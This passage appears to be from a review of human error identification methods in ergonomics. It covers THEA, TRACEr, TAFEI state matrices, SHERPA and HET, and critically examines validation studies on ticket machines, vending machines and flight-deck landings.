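For individual steps, Kirwan combined SHERPA's error modes with those of an older nuclear method and included "rule violation". The team considers this mode when it asks whether the task requires procedures and whether the task is stressful. Rule violation is an odd entry in a list of error modes because it depends on the worker's reasons. A worker who skips a check to save time does the same thing as one who forgets it, but a reminder may help only the one who forgot.

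The team using HERA then asks about performance shaping factors, asks fourteen questions about psychological error mechanisms, and finishes with HEIST and human error HAZOP as further checks. Salmon and colleagues expect the same errors to turn up repeatedly. They call HERA too large and complicated for what it offers, and doubt that it would predict errors better than SHERPA or the Human Error Template (HET), a checklist of twelve error modes for cockpits. Salmon and Stanton helped develop HET, so they were judging a competitor to their own method. At the time of the 2003 review, nobody had yet applied HERA to a real system.

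### THEA's questions for designers

THEA (Technique for Human Error Assessment) is for engineers who are still deciding how a system should work. Fields, Harrison and Wright, in *THEA*, start from a scenario, a detailed account of one occasion on which people use the system. The analyst then asks 18 questions in four groups:

- **Goals:** Does anything prompt the user to pursue the goal? Do goals conflict?
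- **Plans:** Does the user have a practised plan? Could they confuse it with a more common one?
- **Actions:** Is the action difficult? Does its effect depend on the mode the system is in?
- **Perception, interpretation and evaluation:** Can the user see at once what an action has done? Do they have to keep watching for a change?

The groups follow a cycle described by the psychologist Donald Norman, in which a person forms a goal, plans, acts, looks at the result and revises the goal.

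In one scenario, an aircraft is photographing a fishing boat from 200 feet. It is flying on three of its four engines to save fuel when it hits a flock of birds, and two engines fail. The designers have replaced the flight engineer with computer displays, so the two pilots have to handle the emergency alone. Warnings prompt them to shut down the failed engines. But when they switch the display from engine 3 to engine 4, the remaining clean-up actions for engine 3 disappear from the screen, and the pilots may forget to do them.

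A SHERPA analyst could predict the same omission, but Fields and colleagues also ask what prompts the goal, and so find the display fault that makes the omission likely. With another question, they find a conflict between the pilots that isn't in any single step. One pilot is trying to gain power while the other is shutting engines down, and by the time the pilots agree on what to do it may be too late.

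Another question is whether the user can reach the main goal without completing all the sub-goals. Someone using a photocopier can get their copies and leave without their card. A cash machine prevents the equivalent error if it returns the card before giving out any money.

### Repetition, wrong order and extra actions

SHERPA has no separate codes for repeating a step, doing steps in the wrong order, or doing something that isn't in the task. Other researchers included all three in their lists of errors. Whalley (1988) adapted HAZOP's guide words to human error. A team applies ten of them to each task step: not done, less than, more than, as well as, other than, repeated, sooner than, later than, mis-ordered and part of.

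TRACEr (Technique for the Retrospective and Predictive Analysis of Cognitive Errors) came later. Steven Shorrock and Kirwan developed it for air traffic control, as part of a European project that was confusingly also called HERA. Salmon and colleagues reproduce its 23 error modes, which fall into three groups:

- **Selection and quality:** omission; too much; too little; wrong direction; right action on wrong object; wrong action on right object; wrong action on wrong object; extraneous act.
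- **Timing and sequence:** too early; too late; too long; too short; repeated; mis-ordered.
- **Communication:** information not sought or obtained; and information that the controller transmits or records unclearly, incompletely, incorrectly or not at all.

The last group separates transmitting information from recording it, a distinction SHERPA does not make. A controller may tell a pilot the right altitude but write down the wrong one, and a colleague who takes over the shift will work from the wrong number.

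Fields and colleagues also supply seven keywords for describing errors, so the techniques can be compared on the gaps in SHERPA's list:

| Error | SHERPA | Human error HAZOP | HERA | THEA | TRACEr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing a step again | No separate code | Repeated | Action repeated | Repetition | Action repeated |
| Doing steps in the wrong order | No separate code | Mis-ordered | Action in the wrong sequence | Sequence | Mis-ordering |
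| Doing something extra | No separate code | As well as | No separate code | Insertion | Extraneous act |
| Breaking a rule | No separate code | No separate code | Rule violation | No separate code | No separate code |

The light bulb task shows why repetition should have its own entry. A dead bulb looks the same whether the power is on or off, so a person who has already switched it off at the wall may press the switch again and turn the power back on. One of THEA's questions points to this error, since Fields and colleagues warn that people may repeat an action when they get no feedback from it.

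Analysts can easily miss steps done in the wrong order, because the error involves two steps and they usually consider one at a time. In a human error HAZOP of the New Orleans landing, Salmon and colleagues predict that the pilot might check the airspeed only after moving the flaps. The pilot would do both steps correctly, but the aircraft might be going too fast for the new flap setting. They propose letting each flap setting work only within a certain range of speeds.

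Extra actions are harder to predict, even when the keyword list includes them. Fields and colleagues admit that "insertion" and "substitution" give the analyst little guidance. If a pilot has to enter an altitude, "substitution" could mean doing something else instead, entering the altitude in the wrong device, or entering a distance. They suggest that the questions about goals and perception may help more than the keywords. For example, a pilot who reads the wrong display will do something that makes sense for the situation they think they are in.

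TRACEr covers the cause of an error in more detail. After choosing an error mode, the analyst records an "internal error mode", which is the mental function that failed, and then the psychological error mechanism. Suppose a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly and the controller fails to notice. The internal error mode would be a "hearback error". If the controller heard what they expected to hear, the mechanism might be expectation bias.

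### Time, repeated answers and vague remedies

Answering this many questions takes time. In a study that Salmon and colleagues cite, people spent about 90 minutes learning either HEIST or HET. An analysis then took them 110 minutes on average with HEIST and 62 with HET, and HEIST's predictions were the least accurate of the four techniques tested. With THEA, an analyst who asked all 18 questions about each of the video recorder's 17 steps would have 306 questions to answer, whereas SHERPA required the analyst to consider 144 combinations.

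Many of the answers are "no" or "not applicable". Salmon and colleagues reproduce a THEA analysis that uses a slightly longer list of 20 questions to examine setting the date on a video recorder. Four answers led to proposals for changing the machine. The useful one was that the user can move on to the next screen without choosing between a daily and a weekly recording, and can't go back to the option. Two others concerned the date format and the hidden command for displaying today's date, and the fourth repeated both of those problems.

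A HAZOP requires more people. Salmon and colleagues recommend at least eight for a human error HAZOP of a plant, including operators, engineers and a note-taker. At the chemical company ICI, a typical HAZOP took about 40 three-hour meetings. If eight people attended 40 such meetings, they would spend 960 hours in total.

HEIST's ready-made remedies save the analyst some thought, but Salmon and colleagues consider phrases such as "ergonomic design of equipment" too general to be useful. Their HAZOP of the same landing produced more specific proposals, including a warning sound when the aircraft is too slow and a knob that needs a full turn to change the speed by one knot. The knob might create a new problem, since slowing down by 40 knots would take 40 turns. The HAZOP is weaker on causes because it repeatedly lists "pilot inadequacy", which would do little to help a designer choose a remedy.

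The value of the questions also depends on what the analyst knows. An analyst can ask whether an operator might misidentify the state of a reactor, but the analyst needs some knowledge of chemistry to see that a reaction could look like a blockage. Similarly, people who tried a prototype of TRACEr in 1997 found some of its categories confusing, and their most common concern was the time and expertise it required.

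Fields and colleagues recognise that asking every question about every goal would be slow and repetitive. They suggest that the analyst instead ask the questions about the scenario as a whole, then examine only the parts where problems seem likely. This could save most of the work, but the analyst won't look more closely at problems that don't occur to them on the first pass.

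## TAFEI, 1991 to 2005: finding errors in the states of a device

With SHERPA and HEIST, the analyst works from a list of the person's actions and considers the machine only when a step calls for it. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber (2002) criticise most error identification techniques for barely describing the device and depending heavily on the analyst's judgement. They developed TAFEI to help with both problems. The analyst describes the device as a set of states, such as "off" or "heating", and looks for every illegal transition, which is a change of state that the device allows but that doesn't serve the user's goal.

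A transition is "illegal" if it doesn't serve the user's goal, whether or not it breaks a rule. Suppose someone at a cash machine presses the button that shows their balance. The transition is illegal if they came for cash but legal if they came to see their balance, although the machine does the same thing in both cases. The analyst therefore can't find the errors by studying the machine alone.

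Chris Baber and Neville Stanton presented the first version of TAFEI in 1991. In *Task analysis for error identification* (1994), they argued that people struggle with "intelligent" consumer products mainly because the products lack clear, consistent and logical task sequences. They used the same main title for a 2002 article on the theory behind the method and for a later handbook chapter. By the time the chapter appeared, they and other researchers had applied TAFEI to kettles, video recorders, cash machines, medical imaging equipment and high-voltage switchgear.

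Stanton and Baber want designers to accept that "designer error" is the underlying cause of user error, an idea they trace to Chapanis's work on the B-17. Chapanis suggested disabling the landing gear switch after landing, as an alternative to making the two switches easier to tell apart. Pressing it by mistake would then have no effect. An analyst using TAFEI looks for chances to make wrong actions ineffective in this way at every point in a task.

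### From task analysis to matrix

The analyst chooses one goal and writes an HTA for it, then draws a state-space diagram, a chain of boxes that runs from the device's starting state to the state in which the user has reached the goal. Each box lists the exits from that state, which Baber and Stanton describe as the things the device is "waiting for". A cash machine that has just accepted a card is waiting for the PIN, and then for the user to choose cash, a balance and so on. The device's handbook usually contains enough information to draw the diagram, but Baber and Stanton recommend asking the designers.

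The analyst then labels each arrow between the boxes with the HTA plan or task step that produces the change, or with "M" if the machine makes the change by itself. The two descriptions often don't fit together at first, so the analyst has to revise both. It also helps to note the by-products of each state, such as the steam from a boiling kettle, because some are hazards.

Finally, the analyst draws a matrix that lists every state down the side as a starting point and along the top as a destination. The rule for filling it in is short:

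    for each state i:
        for each state j:
            if the device cannot go from i to j:  write "–" (impossible)
            else if the change serves the goal:   write "L" (legal)
            else:                                 write "I" (illegal)

In the first test, the analyst asks only whether anything in the device's design prevents the change, not whether a sensible person would make it. This leaves less room for disagreement than SHERPA's judgement of credibility, though analysts can still disagree about which states to put in the diagram.

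### Boiling a kettle

Salmon and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simple electric kettle that the user has to switch off by hand. The HTA has five main tasks: (1) fill the kettle, (2) switch it on, (3) check the water, (4) switch it off and (5) pour. The kettle passes through seven states:

Empty → Filled → On → Heating → Boiling → Off → Pouring

The user makes the first two changes with tasks 1 and 2, and the last two with tasks 4 and 5. The kettle makes the middle two by itself. Task 3 has no arrow because looking at the water doesn't change the kettle.

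The matrix below has 49 cells because there are seven states. The letters A to G mark the illegal transitions, and the blank cells are also blank in the original.

| From / to | Empty | Filled | On | Heating | Boiling | Off | Pouring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | – | L | A | – | – | – | B |
| Filled | | – | L | – | – | – | C |
| On | | | – | L | – | – | D |
| Heating | | | | | L | – | E |
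| Boiling | | | | | F | L | G |
| Off | | | | | | | L |
| Pouring | | | | | | | |

Baber and Stanton aim to make every illegal transition impossible. Some published remedies would do this, but others only give the user more information, so the last column lists a stricter suggestion for each error.

| Error | What the user does | Published remedy | A change that would make it impossible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
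| A | Switches on an empty kettle | Transparent walls; a link to the water supply | A switch that works only when there is water inside |
| B | Pours from an empty kettle | Transparent walls; a link to the water supply | A locked spout |
| C | Pours cold water | Constant hot water; heating that starts when the filled kettle goes on its base | A locked spout |
| D | Pours just after switching on | A temperature display | A locked spout |
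| E | Pours while the water is heating | A temperature display | A locked spout |
| F | Leaves the kettle boiling | Automatic cut-off | Automatic cut-off |
| G | Pours before switching off | Automatic cut-off | A locked spout |

Five of the seven errors end in "Pouring", so a single lock that opens only when the water has boiled and the power is off would prevent all five. This is easy to see in the matrix, where the five letters are in one column, but an analyst going through the task step by step could easily propose five separate remedies. The lock would also stop people from pouring out cold water, which they sometimes want to do, for instance to replace yesterday's water. Pouring cold water counts as an error here only because the analyst chose boiling water as the goal.

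Some cells in the matrix are questionable. It marks the change from "Heating" to "Off" as impossible, but a user can surely switch off a kettle before it boils. If "Off" means "off and boiled", the cell is correct, and switching the kettle off early returns it to "Filled". But the published matrix leaves every move back to an earlier state blank, so this error doesn't appear there either.

The diagonal cells, which stand for staying in the same state, are also inconsistent. The matrix counts leaving the kettle boiling as an error (Error F) but marks staying in "Filled" as impossible, even though someone could forget to switch on a full kettle. Baber and Stanton's 2002 article does count doing nothing as an illegal transition when someone is supposed to be adjusting a wristwatch.

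### The video recorder again

Salmon and colleagues also include a TAFEI analysis of the video recorder task that they use to illustrate SHERPA, and both analyses start from the same HTA. The TAFEI matrix has 11 states and therefore 121 cells, of which 13 are illegal transitions. The analysts reduce these 13 to six types of error, and the 21 errors in the SHERPA table also to six.

| Type of error | SHERPA | TAFEI |
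| --- | --- | --- |
| Not inserting a cassette | Yes | Yes |
| Not selecting the programme number | Yes | Yes |
| Not waiting | Yes (five seconds after setting the start time) | Yes (for the "on" light) |
| Not entering the recording details | Yes, and entering them wrongly | Yes |
| Not checking the clock | Yes | No |
| Not pressing the buttons that confirm the settings | Yes | No |
| Switching the recorder off by accident | No | Yes |
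| Inserting the cassette while the recorder is off | No | Yes |

TAFEI's list omits the clock check because looking at the clock doesn't change the recorder's state, so skipping the check isn't a transition. Checking the water has no arrow in the kettle diagram for the same reason. SHERPA has a code for an omitted check, and the error matters because a recorder with the wrong time will record the wrong programme.

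Switching the recorder off by accident is the opposite case, an extra action that belongs to no task step. An analyst using TAFEI considers every pair of states, including "on" and "off", and so finds the error without imagining the circumstances. TAFEI therefore covers some of the extra actions that SHERPA misses, namely those that change the machine's state.

It is less clear why the confirming buttons are missing from TAFEI's list. The diagram includes a state in which the recorder is waiting for the last of these buttons, and a user who forgets to press it leaves the recorder in that state. If the analysts had treated this omission like leaving the kettle boiling, they would have found the error.

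The totals of six depend on how the analysts grouped the errors, so they shouldn't be taken too seriously. For example, SHERPA's table includes inserting the cassette the wrong way round, which doesn't fit any of its six types. The TAFEI analysts also flagged one legal transition, in which the user has to return to the same programming state several times to enter the channel, the day and the times. They thought people were likely to leave something out.

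In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber (2005) call SHERPA a "divergent" technique and TAFEI a "convergent" one. A SHERPA analyst tries up to ten error modes on an action and may keep many of them. A TAFEI analyst can choose only from the transitions between the listed states, so even beginners predict few errors that never happen. The video recorder evidence suggests that this restriction also makes analysts miss some errors that matter, and Salmon and colleagues suggest using the two techniques together.

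### Wrong values and wrong turnings

A user can also reach the right state with the wrong value. In their handbook chapter, Baber and Stanton analyse changing the date on a digital watch to March 1st. The watch has four buttons and four relevant states: showing the time (0), choosing a mode (1), setting the date (2) and showing the date (3). Most of the buttons do something different in each state.

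| From / to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 Showing the time | I | L | I | I |
| 1 Choosing a mode | L | I | L | I |
| 2 Setting the date | I | L | L | I |
| 3 Showing the date | I | I | I | I |

While setting the date, the user presses "up" or "down" until the right number appears. Each press leaves the watch in state 2, which is marked as a legal transition in the matrix. A user who presses "up" once too often and confirms March 2nd has therefore made only legal transitions. To catch this error, the analyst would need a separate state for every date.

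The bottom row shows another problem. If the user presses the wrong button at the start and the watch shows the date, they should go back to the time display and try again, but the matrix marks this and every other move from state 3 as illegal. TAFEI has no equivalent of SHERPA's recovery column, so the user's correction looks like a second error. The matrix for the wristwatch in the 2002 article has the same problem. The user should pull the winder out two stops to change the time, but if they stop at the first, the matrix marks even pulling it out to the second as illegal.

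The matrix has eleven illegal cells and five legal ones. Eleven seems too many. The diagram shows no button that goes straight from the time display to setting the date, so by the rule for filling in the matrix, that cell should be marked "impossible". Baber and Stanton mark it as illegal because the user can press any button at any time, but being able to press any button doesn't mean the user can go straight to any state.

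### Why people choose the wrong exit

An analyst can see from the matrix that a user could press the wrong button, but not why they would. Baber and Stanton acknowledge that the original TAFEI dealt well with slips but not always with mistakes. They developed a theory of "rewritable routines" to explain what users are thinking.

According to the theory, most people start using a machine without a complete plan or an accurate mental model of it, and rely on two kinds of routine. *Global prototypical routines* are habits that work on many devices, such as turning a tap anticlockwise to get water. *State-specific routines* are guesses about what to do next, based on how the device looks at that moment. The user compares the possible routines with their goal, picks one and acts. When the device changes state, a new guess replaces the old one in working memory, which is why Baber and Stanton call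 the routines rewritable.

Their best example is a ticket machine. People used to vending machines expect to put the money in first, while people used to ticket offices expect to ask for the ticket first. Designers seem to have had the ticket office in mind, but many users insert their money straight away, and many machines have a label telling them not to. In another example, a mobile phone has a button showing a green raised handset and one showing a red lowered handset. The red button switches the phone on, but a new user might well press the green one, because picking up the handset starts a call on an ordinary telephone.

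The direct evidence for the theory was slight. Baber and Stanton gave nine people blank outlines of CD players and asked where they would expect to find ten functions. At least seven people agreed about several controls on some layouts, and about the volume control on every layout. This suggests that people have expectations about where controls should be, but the study didn't test whether they replace one routine with another as they go along.

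Baber and Stanton conclude that a machine should offer few options at each stage and make it obvious which one leads to the user's goal. Baber and a colleague applied this to the ticket machines on the London Underground, combining TAFEI with observation of passengers. Their proposals led to a change from buttons to a touch screen, which the manufacturer then introduced across the network. Many consumer products instead have many exits from every state so that nobody gets stuck. TAFEI will always list many illegal transitions for such a product, even if its users like the flexibility.

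The handbook chapter also describes how the state diagram could help predict how long a task takes. Suppose pressing a button on the digital watch takes 200 milliseconds, and the user picks the right one with a probability of 0.8. If every wrong press returned the watch to the time display, the user would need 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 presses on average, or 250 milliseconds. Noticing the mistake would probably take much longer than correcting it, so a realistic model would have to include that time too. The probabilities are only illustrative.

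### How quickly the matrix grows

With *n* states, the matrix has *n*² cells. This is manageable for a kettle with seven states, but the number of states grows quickly when the user can change several settings independently. Ten on/off switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which would need a matrix of more than a million cells.

Even the kettle has this problem on a small scale. Error A puts an empty kettle in the state "On", which is also the state of a full kettle just after the user switches it on. In the matrix, the next legal changes are to "Heating" and then "Boiling", but an empty kettle will never boil. To distinguish the two cases, the analyst would have to record the water level and the power separately, and then perhaps the temperature and whether the kettle is upright.

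The imaginary dishwasher in a holiday home in Baber and Stanton's 2002 article is a better test. It has five wash cycles, a pre-wash that can be on or off, three detergent strengths, two water settings (soft or hard) and three finishes, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 180 combinations. The door can also be open or closed, the machine loaded or empty, and the power on or off, which makes 1,440 states and a matrix of 2,073,600 cells. At five seconds a cell, an analyst working 40 hours a week would need 72 weeks to fill it in. The analyst would also have to sort through many trivial cells to find the rest.

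Barry Kirwan made this criticism in 1998. According to Salmon and colleagues, he thought the diagrams and matrix might become unwieldy even for moderately complex systems. Baber and Stanton have two answers.

The first is to analyse one goal at a time. They suggest choosing two to five goals that represent the normal use of a product, and including only the states that matter for each. For the dishwasher, they choose the goal of loading the machine and switching it on without changing any settings. The main sequence then has only four states, and the analyst quickly finds an illegal transition from the first state to the last, which is switching on an empty machine.

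But this goal also excludes the error that a guest is most likely to make. If the previous user set the machine for lightly soiled glasses, a guest who loads it with greasy plates and presses "Wash" will follow the legal path and have to wash everything again. Baber and Stanton explain this case with their theory of routines. The guest may assume that the current settings are the default, or fear making things worse by changing them. This explanation is useful to a designer, but the error isn't in the matrix, so the analyst has to think of it first.

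The second answer is to nest the analysis. The analyst draws a small diagram of the main states, then a separate one for what happens inside each. Suppose a device has 30 states that fall into five groups of six. A single matrix would have 900 cells, while five small matrices and one for the groups would have 5 × 36 + 25 = 205. The total is smaller because the analysis leaves out most of the connections between individual states in different groups. If a user can jump from the middle of one group to the middle of another, the top-level matrix may show that the jump is possible but not which state the user would reach.

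Nesting also doesn't help if the analyst can't get the state diagrams. Salmon and colleagues mention a study of pilot error that found none existed for Boeing and Airbus aircraft, so the analyst would have had to construct them.

In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber accept that the method has mostly suited one person using one device, in tasks with separate steps and a clear boundary between the person and the machine. They see no theoretical obstacle to nesting, and point to the work on high-voltage switchgear as a start, but want to find out first how well TAFEI performs on simple devices.

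## Testing the predictions against real errors, 1996 to 2010

Kirwan's reviews relied on expert judgement, and the 1987 calibration study didn't count false alarms. From 1996, researchers compared predictions with observed or reported errors. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber explain that opinions of a technique are weak evidence because a technique can seem able to predict errors when it can't. They want ergonomics to adopt the standard of psychological testing, where a new test must prove consistent and accurate before people use it widely.

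### How to score the predictions

Suppose an analyst predicts the errors that people will make with a machine, and an observer then watches people use it. Each possible error belongs in one of four cells:

| | Someone made the error | Nobody made the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Analyst predicted it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Analyst didn't predict it** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The researchers combine the four counts into a sensitivity index:

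Sensitivity index = ½ × [hits / (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)]

The first fraction is the share of real errors that the analyst predicted. The rest of the bracket is the share of non-errors that the analyst left out. The index is the average of the two shares.

The index runs from 0 to 1, but an analyst can score 0.5 without any skill, either by predicting every possible error, which gives (1 + 0)/2, or by predicting none, which gives (0 + 1)/2. A score of 0.7 is therefore only 0.2 above that baseline.

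An analyst can also score well despite many false alarms. Suppose an analyst has 8 hits, 2 misses, 20 false alarms and 70 correct rejections. The index is (0.80 + 0.78)/2, or about 0.79, although only 8 of the 28 predictions (29%) are right. If 100 obviously impossible errors were added to the list, such as inserting a coin into a machine with no coin slot, and the analyst rejected them all, the index would rise to about 0.85 even though the predictions had not changed.

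Testing the predictions requires someone to decide how many possible errors there are. For TAFEI, Stanton and Baber take the number from the cells of the transition matrix, many of which stand for changes the machine can't make.

### Ticket machines on the London Underground

Baber and Stanton published the first of these tests in 1996. Two expert analysts used TAFEI and Predictive Human Error Analysis, the version of SHERPA in the chemical engineers' handbook, to predict the errors passengers would make at a ticket machine. An observer recorded more than 300 purchases.

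Baber and Stanton's *Rewritable Routines in Human Interaction with Public Technology* describes the main errors. Passengers tended to treat every machine as if it gave change, though a machine could also be taking exact money only, waiting or closed. A display about a metre above the machine and a smaller one on the machine itself showed which mode it was in, but passengers either didn't see these displays or ignored them.

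Stanton and Baber's 2002 article reports 15 types of error associated with buying a ticket. SHERPA predicted 12 of them, and passengers made nine of those. TAFEI predicted ten, and passengers made all ten. The article doesn't give the number of types that passengers made, but the figures are consistent if they made 12 and the other three were SHERPA's false alarms. SHERPA would then have found 75% of the real errors and TAFEI 83%, which is close to the 80% that Baber and Stanton report for TAFEI elsewhere.

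Later accounts of the result vary. *Validating TAFEI* gives a sensitivity of 0.8 in one place and expert performance of 90% in another. Ten hits, two misses and no false alarms would give an index of 0.92, which may be where the 90% comes from.

Baber and Stanton also found that prediction took far less time than observation to reach comparable results. However, 90% of the error types appeared in the first 20 purchases, and no new ones appeared after 75. If the estimate of 12 types is right, anyone who watched 20 passengers would have found more of the errors than either expert predicted. The advantage of prediction is that designers can use it before the machine exists.

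Dialogue Error Analysis, a different technique, had a similar result in a study of ticket machines. *Error analysis of ticket vending machines* (1998) reports that an initial inspection predicted much of the pattern of errors that people later made. It suggests that the technique is good enough to find most problems with relatively simple machines.

The ticket machine test had only two analysts, so it couldn't separate the effect of a technique from the skill of the person using it. It also didn't show whether a beginner could get the same results.

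### Beginners and a chocolate machine

To find out, Stanton and his colleagues asked students to predict the errors people would make when buying a Lion bar from a vending machine. The bar cost 24p and the buyer had a 50p coin, so the task included collecting the change. Observers watched 75 purchases without the buyers' knowledge and found nine types of error. (Stanton and Baber mention 11 types in the text of their 2005 paper, but their tables and their list of errors use nine.)

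Three groups of 36 students attended a two-hour lecture on human error, which included a video on accidents such as the Tenerife collision. One group then relied on its own judgement, while the other two had another hour of training, one in SHERPA and the other in TAFEI. The SHERPA results first appeared in 1998, and the two later papers compare them with TAFEI.

| Average per student, first attempt | Own judgement | TAFEI | SHERPA |
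| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits, out of 9 | 2.8 | 4.3 | about 6 |
| False alarms | 1.8 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 61% | 74% | just under 30% |
| Sensitivity index | about 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 to 0.76 |

Some of these figures are estimates. Stanton and Baber give SHERPA's range of scores over several attempts and a false alarm rate of about 20%, which together imply about six hits. They don't give an index for the students who used their own judgement, so the figure in the table is an estimate based on the number of possible errors used for TAFEI.

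SHERPA and TAFEI have almost the same index, but SHERPA gives a designer many more false alarms. A typical TAFEI student predicted six errors, of which four were real. A typical SHERPA student predicted more than 20 and found one or two more real errors than the TAFEI student. Stanton and Baber think beginners using SHERPA prefer to be cautious, and they worry that people will stop believing an analyst who raises too many false alarms. Whether the extra predictions are worth the trouble depends on the machine. The designer of a chlorine plant might accept 15 false alarms to find one or two more real errors, but the designer of a chocolate machine doesn't need to.

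Stanton and Baber conclude that structured techniques predict errors better than heuristic evaluation, in which a few people use general principles to look for faults in a product. Their experiment doesn't quite test this. The students in the judgement group had learned to distinguish slips, lapses and mistakes, but had no design principles to apply. The researchers also gave a finished HTA to the other groups but not to this one. A list of the steps might help people remember that buyers can forget their change, even without a technique. A fairer test would have included a group with the HTA but no error list or matrix.

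The TAFEI group repeated the exercise twice, at weekly intervals. Their average index rose from 0.73 to 0.78 and then 0.79, while their average number of hits rose from 4.3 to 5.4 and stayed there. Stanton and Baber attribute this to practice, but the students also had access to the observed errors after each attempt, so they could have improved by remembering the answers. They still missed many errors. For example, only one of the 36 students predicted at first that a buyer might push the flap too early. Eleven predicted it the second time and 14 the third, so 22 still left it out after two chances to see that it happened.

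The students weren't very consistent either. The correlation between their scores was 0.46 from the first attempt to the second and 0.67 from the second to the third. For SHERPA, the equivalent figures ranged from 0.32 to 0.65.

Chocolate machines are very simple devices. Stanton and Baber cite a 1999 study by Stanton and Mark Young, which included car radio-cassette players and suggested that beginners struggle to analyse complex devices in a limited time. Stanton and Baber doubt that a beginner could analyse a complex system successfully at all, because the analyst has to know both the technique and the system.

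### SHERPA on the flight deck

After accidents involving highly automated airliners at Nagoya, Cali and Strasbourg, the US Federal Aviation Administration commissioned a study of cockpit design. The 1996 report recommended that regulators check new flight decks, before certifying them, for features that lead crews into error. Test pilots or engineers would often do this checking, rather than specialists in human error, so regulators had a practical reason to care how well beginners could predict errors.

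In 2005, Harris, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, tested whether such people could use SHERPA. Eight engineering graduates predicted the errors pilots could make during an automatic landing at New Orleans, the same task Salmon and colleagues used to illustrate HEIST. They worked from a finished HTA, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on a flight simulator. They repeated the analysis four weeks later.

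For the real errors, the researchers sent a questionnaire to pilots who flew the aircraft, and 46 replied. The pilots answered yes or no to 70 questions about whether they had made a particular error or knew of another pilot who had. Among the results:

- 78% had turned the heading knob when they meant to change the speed.
- 46% had flown with the wrong air pressure set.
- 39% had failed to monitor the glide slope and found that the aircraft hadn't intercepted it.
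- 20% had forgotten to lower the landing gear until someone reminded them.

Unlike accident records, a questionnaire can reveal errors that pilots corrected and never reported. But the researchers based many of the questions on the same HTA that they gave to the analysts. They added errors from watching flights and talking to pilots, and left space for comments, but an error that the HTA overlooked was still less likely to appear in either the questionnaire or the analysts' predictions. The scoring also counted all errors equally. An analyst who predicted that pilots would confuse the heading knob, as most had, earned one hit, the same as for predicting an error that a single pilot had heard about.

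The average index was 0.68 for the first analysis and 0.71 for the second. (The paper's text gives "circa 0.6", which doesn't match its table.) Just over half of the predictions were right each time. The second time, the eight analysts together made 64 more correct predictions and 64 more false ones. Harris and colleagues consider this acceptable in an industry where missing an error is worse than predicting one that never happens.

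Analysts can get the same score on the index with very different predictions. In the second analysis, one analyst predicted 214 errors, including 98 of the 104 real ones, and another predicted 113, including 71 of the real ones. Both scored 0.76. A regulator who wanted to catch as many errors as possible would prefer the longer list, while an engineer with a week to fix the cockpit might prefer the shorter one.

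The paper also gives a correlation of about 0.7 between the two occasions. This can't be the correlation for the index, because the eight pairs of scores in the table have a correlation of only about 0.3. Perhaps the researchers compared the individual predictions instead. Analysts who scored well on the index the first time didn't reliably do so the second.

Harris and colleagues cite an earlier review that found SHERPA would have predicted many of the errors behind past aviation accidents. This is weaker evidence than the questionnaire, because a reviewer who knows how an accident happened can easily find an error mode that fits.

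### The Human Error Template

The same group of researchers also developed the Human Error Template (HET) for cockpits. The analyst tries each of its twelve error modes on every bottom-level step of the HTA:

- **Execution:** failure to execute the task; incomplete execution; execution in the wrong direction; wrong task executed; task repeated; execution on the wrong interface element.
- **Timing and amount:** too early; too late; too much; too little.
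- **Other:** misread information; any other error.

HET doesn't group its error modes into families, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether entering a number is an action, a retrieval or a communication. It includes repetition, which SHERPA leaves out, and separates "too early" from "too late". Like SHERPA, it has no mode for doing steps in the wrong order. The analyst can record an unusual error under the final entry, but that entry doesn't help them think of one.

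For each credible error, the analyst describes what the pilot would do and what would happen as a result, then rates the error's likelihood and criticality as low, medium or high. According to Salmon and colleagues, if an error is rated high on both, that part of the interface fails certification.

HET's rule depends heavily on the likelihood rating. In the published extract from their SHERPA analysis, Harris and colleagues rate dialling the speed with the heading knob as high in criticality but only medium in probability. With those ratings the knob would pass under HET, although 78% of the pilots had made the error.

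Stanton, Harris and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)*, compared HET with SHERPA, human error HAZOP and HEIST. The task was again an approach and landing in a highly automated airliner, and the real errors again came from pilots' reports. HET predicted these errors better than the other three techniques and was much quicker to use than HEIST.

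The test may have favoured HET. Its designers chose the twelve error modes partly by studying errors that pilots had made. If they studied the same reports that they used for the test, or similar ones, the list would fit those reports well. The other three techniques came from nuclear and chemical plants. A test on another phase of flight, or with another type of aircraft, would show whether HET's advantage depends on the landing task.

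### Combining several analysts

One analyst may find an error that another overlooks. Harris and colleagues report that combining the predictions of their eight analysts raised the index to about 0.9. At least one analyst had predicted 52 of the 57 types of error that the pilots reported, and the combined predictions included only four false alarms.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the results for individual analysts. If a prediction counts when any analyst makes it, the group must have at least as many false alarms as each of its members. The highest individual counts were 86 in the first analysis and 116 in the second. The combined table also covers 240 possible errors, 57 of them real, while nearly all the individual results cover 373, 104 of them real. The researchers may have merged similar errors before combining the lists, but the paper doesn't describe this. If the group's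 predictions were counted in the same way as the individual results, the group could have scored at most about 0.84 for the first analysis and 0.78 for the second, even if it had found every real error.

A simple calculation shows why a bigger group of analysts isn't always better. Suppose there are 10 real errors and 90 that never happen. Each analyst has a 0.6 probability of predicting each real error and a 0.1 probability of predicting each false one, and the analysts work independently. The table gives the expected results when the group keeps every prediction that any member makes.

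| Analysts | Hits | False alarms | Share of predictions that are right | Sensitivity index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 40% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 17.1 | 33% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 24.4 | 28% | 0.83 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 51.3 | 16% | 0.71 |

A second analyst helps a lot because many real errors are still unfound. By the eighth, the group has found almost all of them, and each new analyst adds mostly false alarms. Real analysts have similar training and read the same HTA, so their lists would overlap more than this, and each extra analyst would add fewer real errors and fewer false alarms. A group could also keep only the errors that two or more members predict, which would remove many false alarms but also the real errors that only one person noticed.

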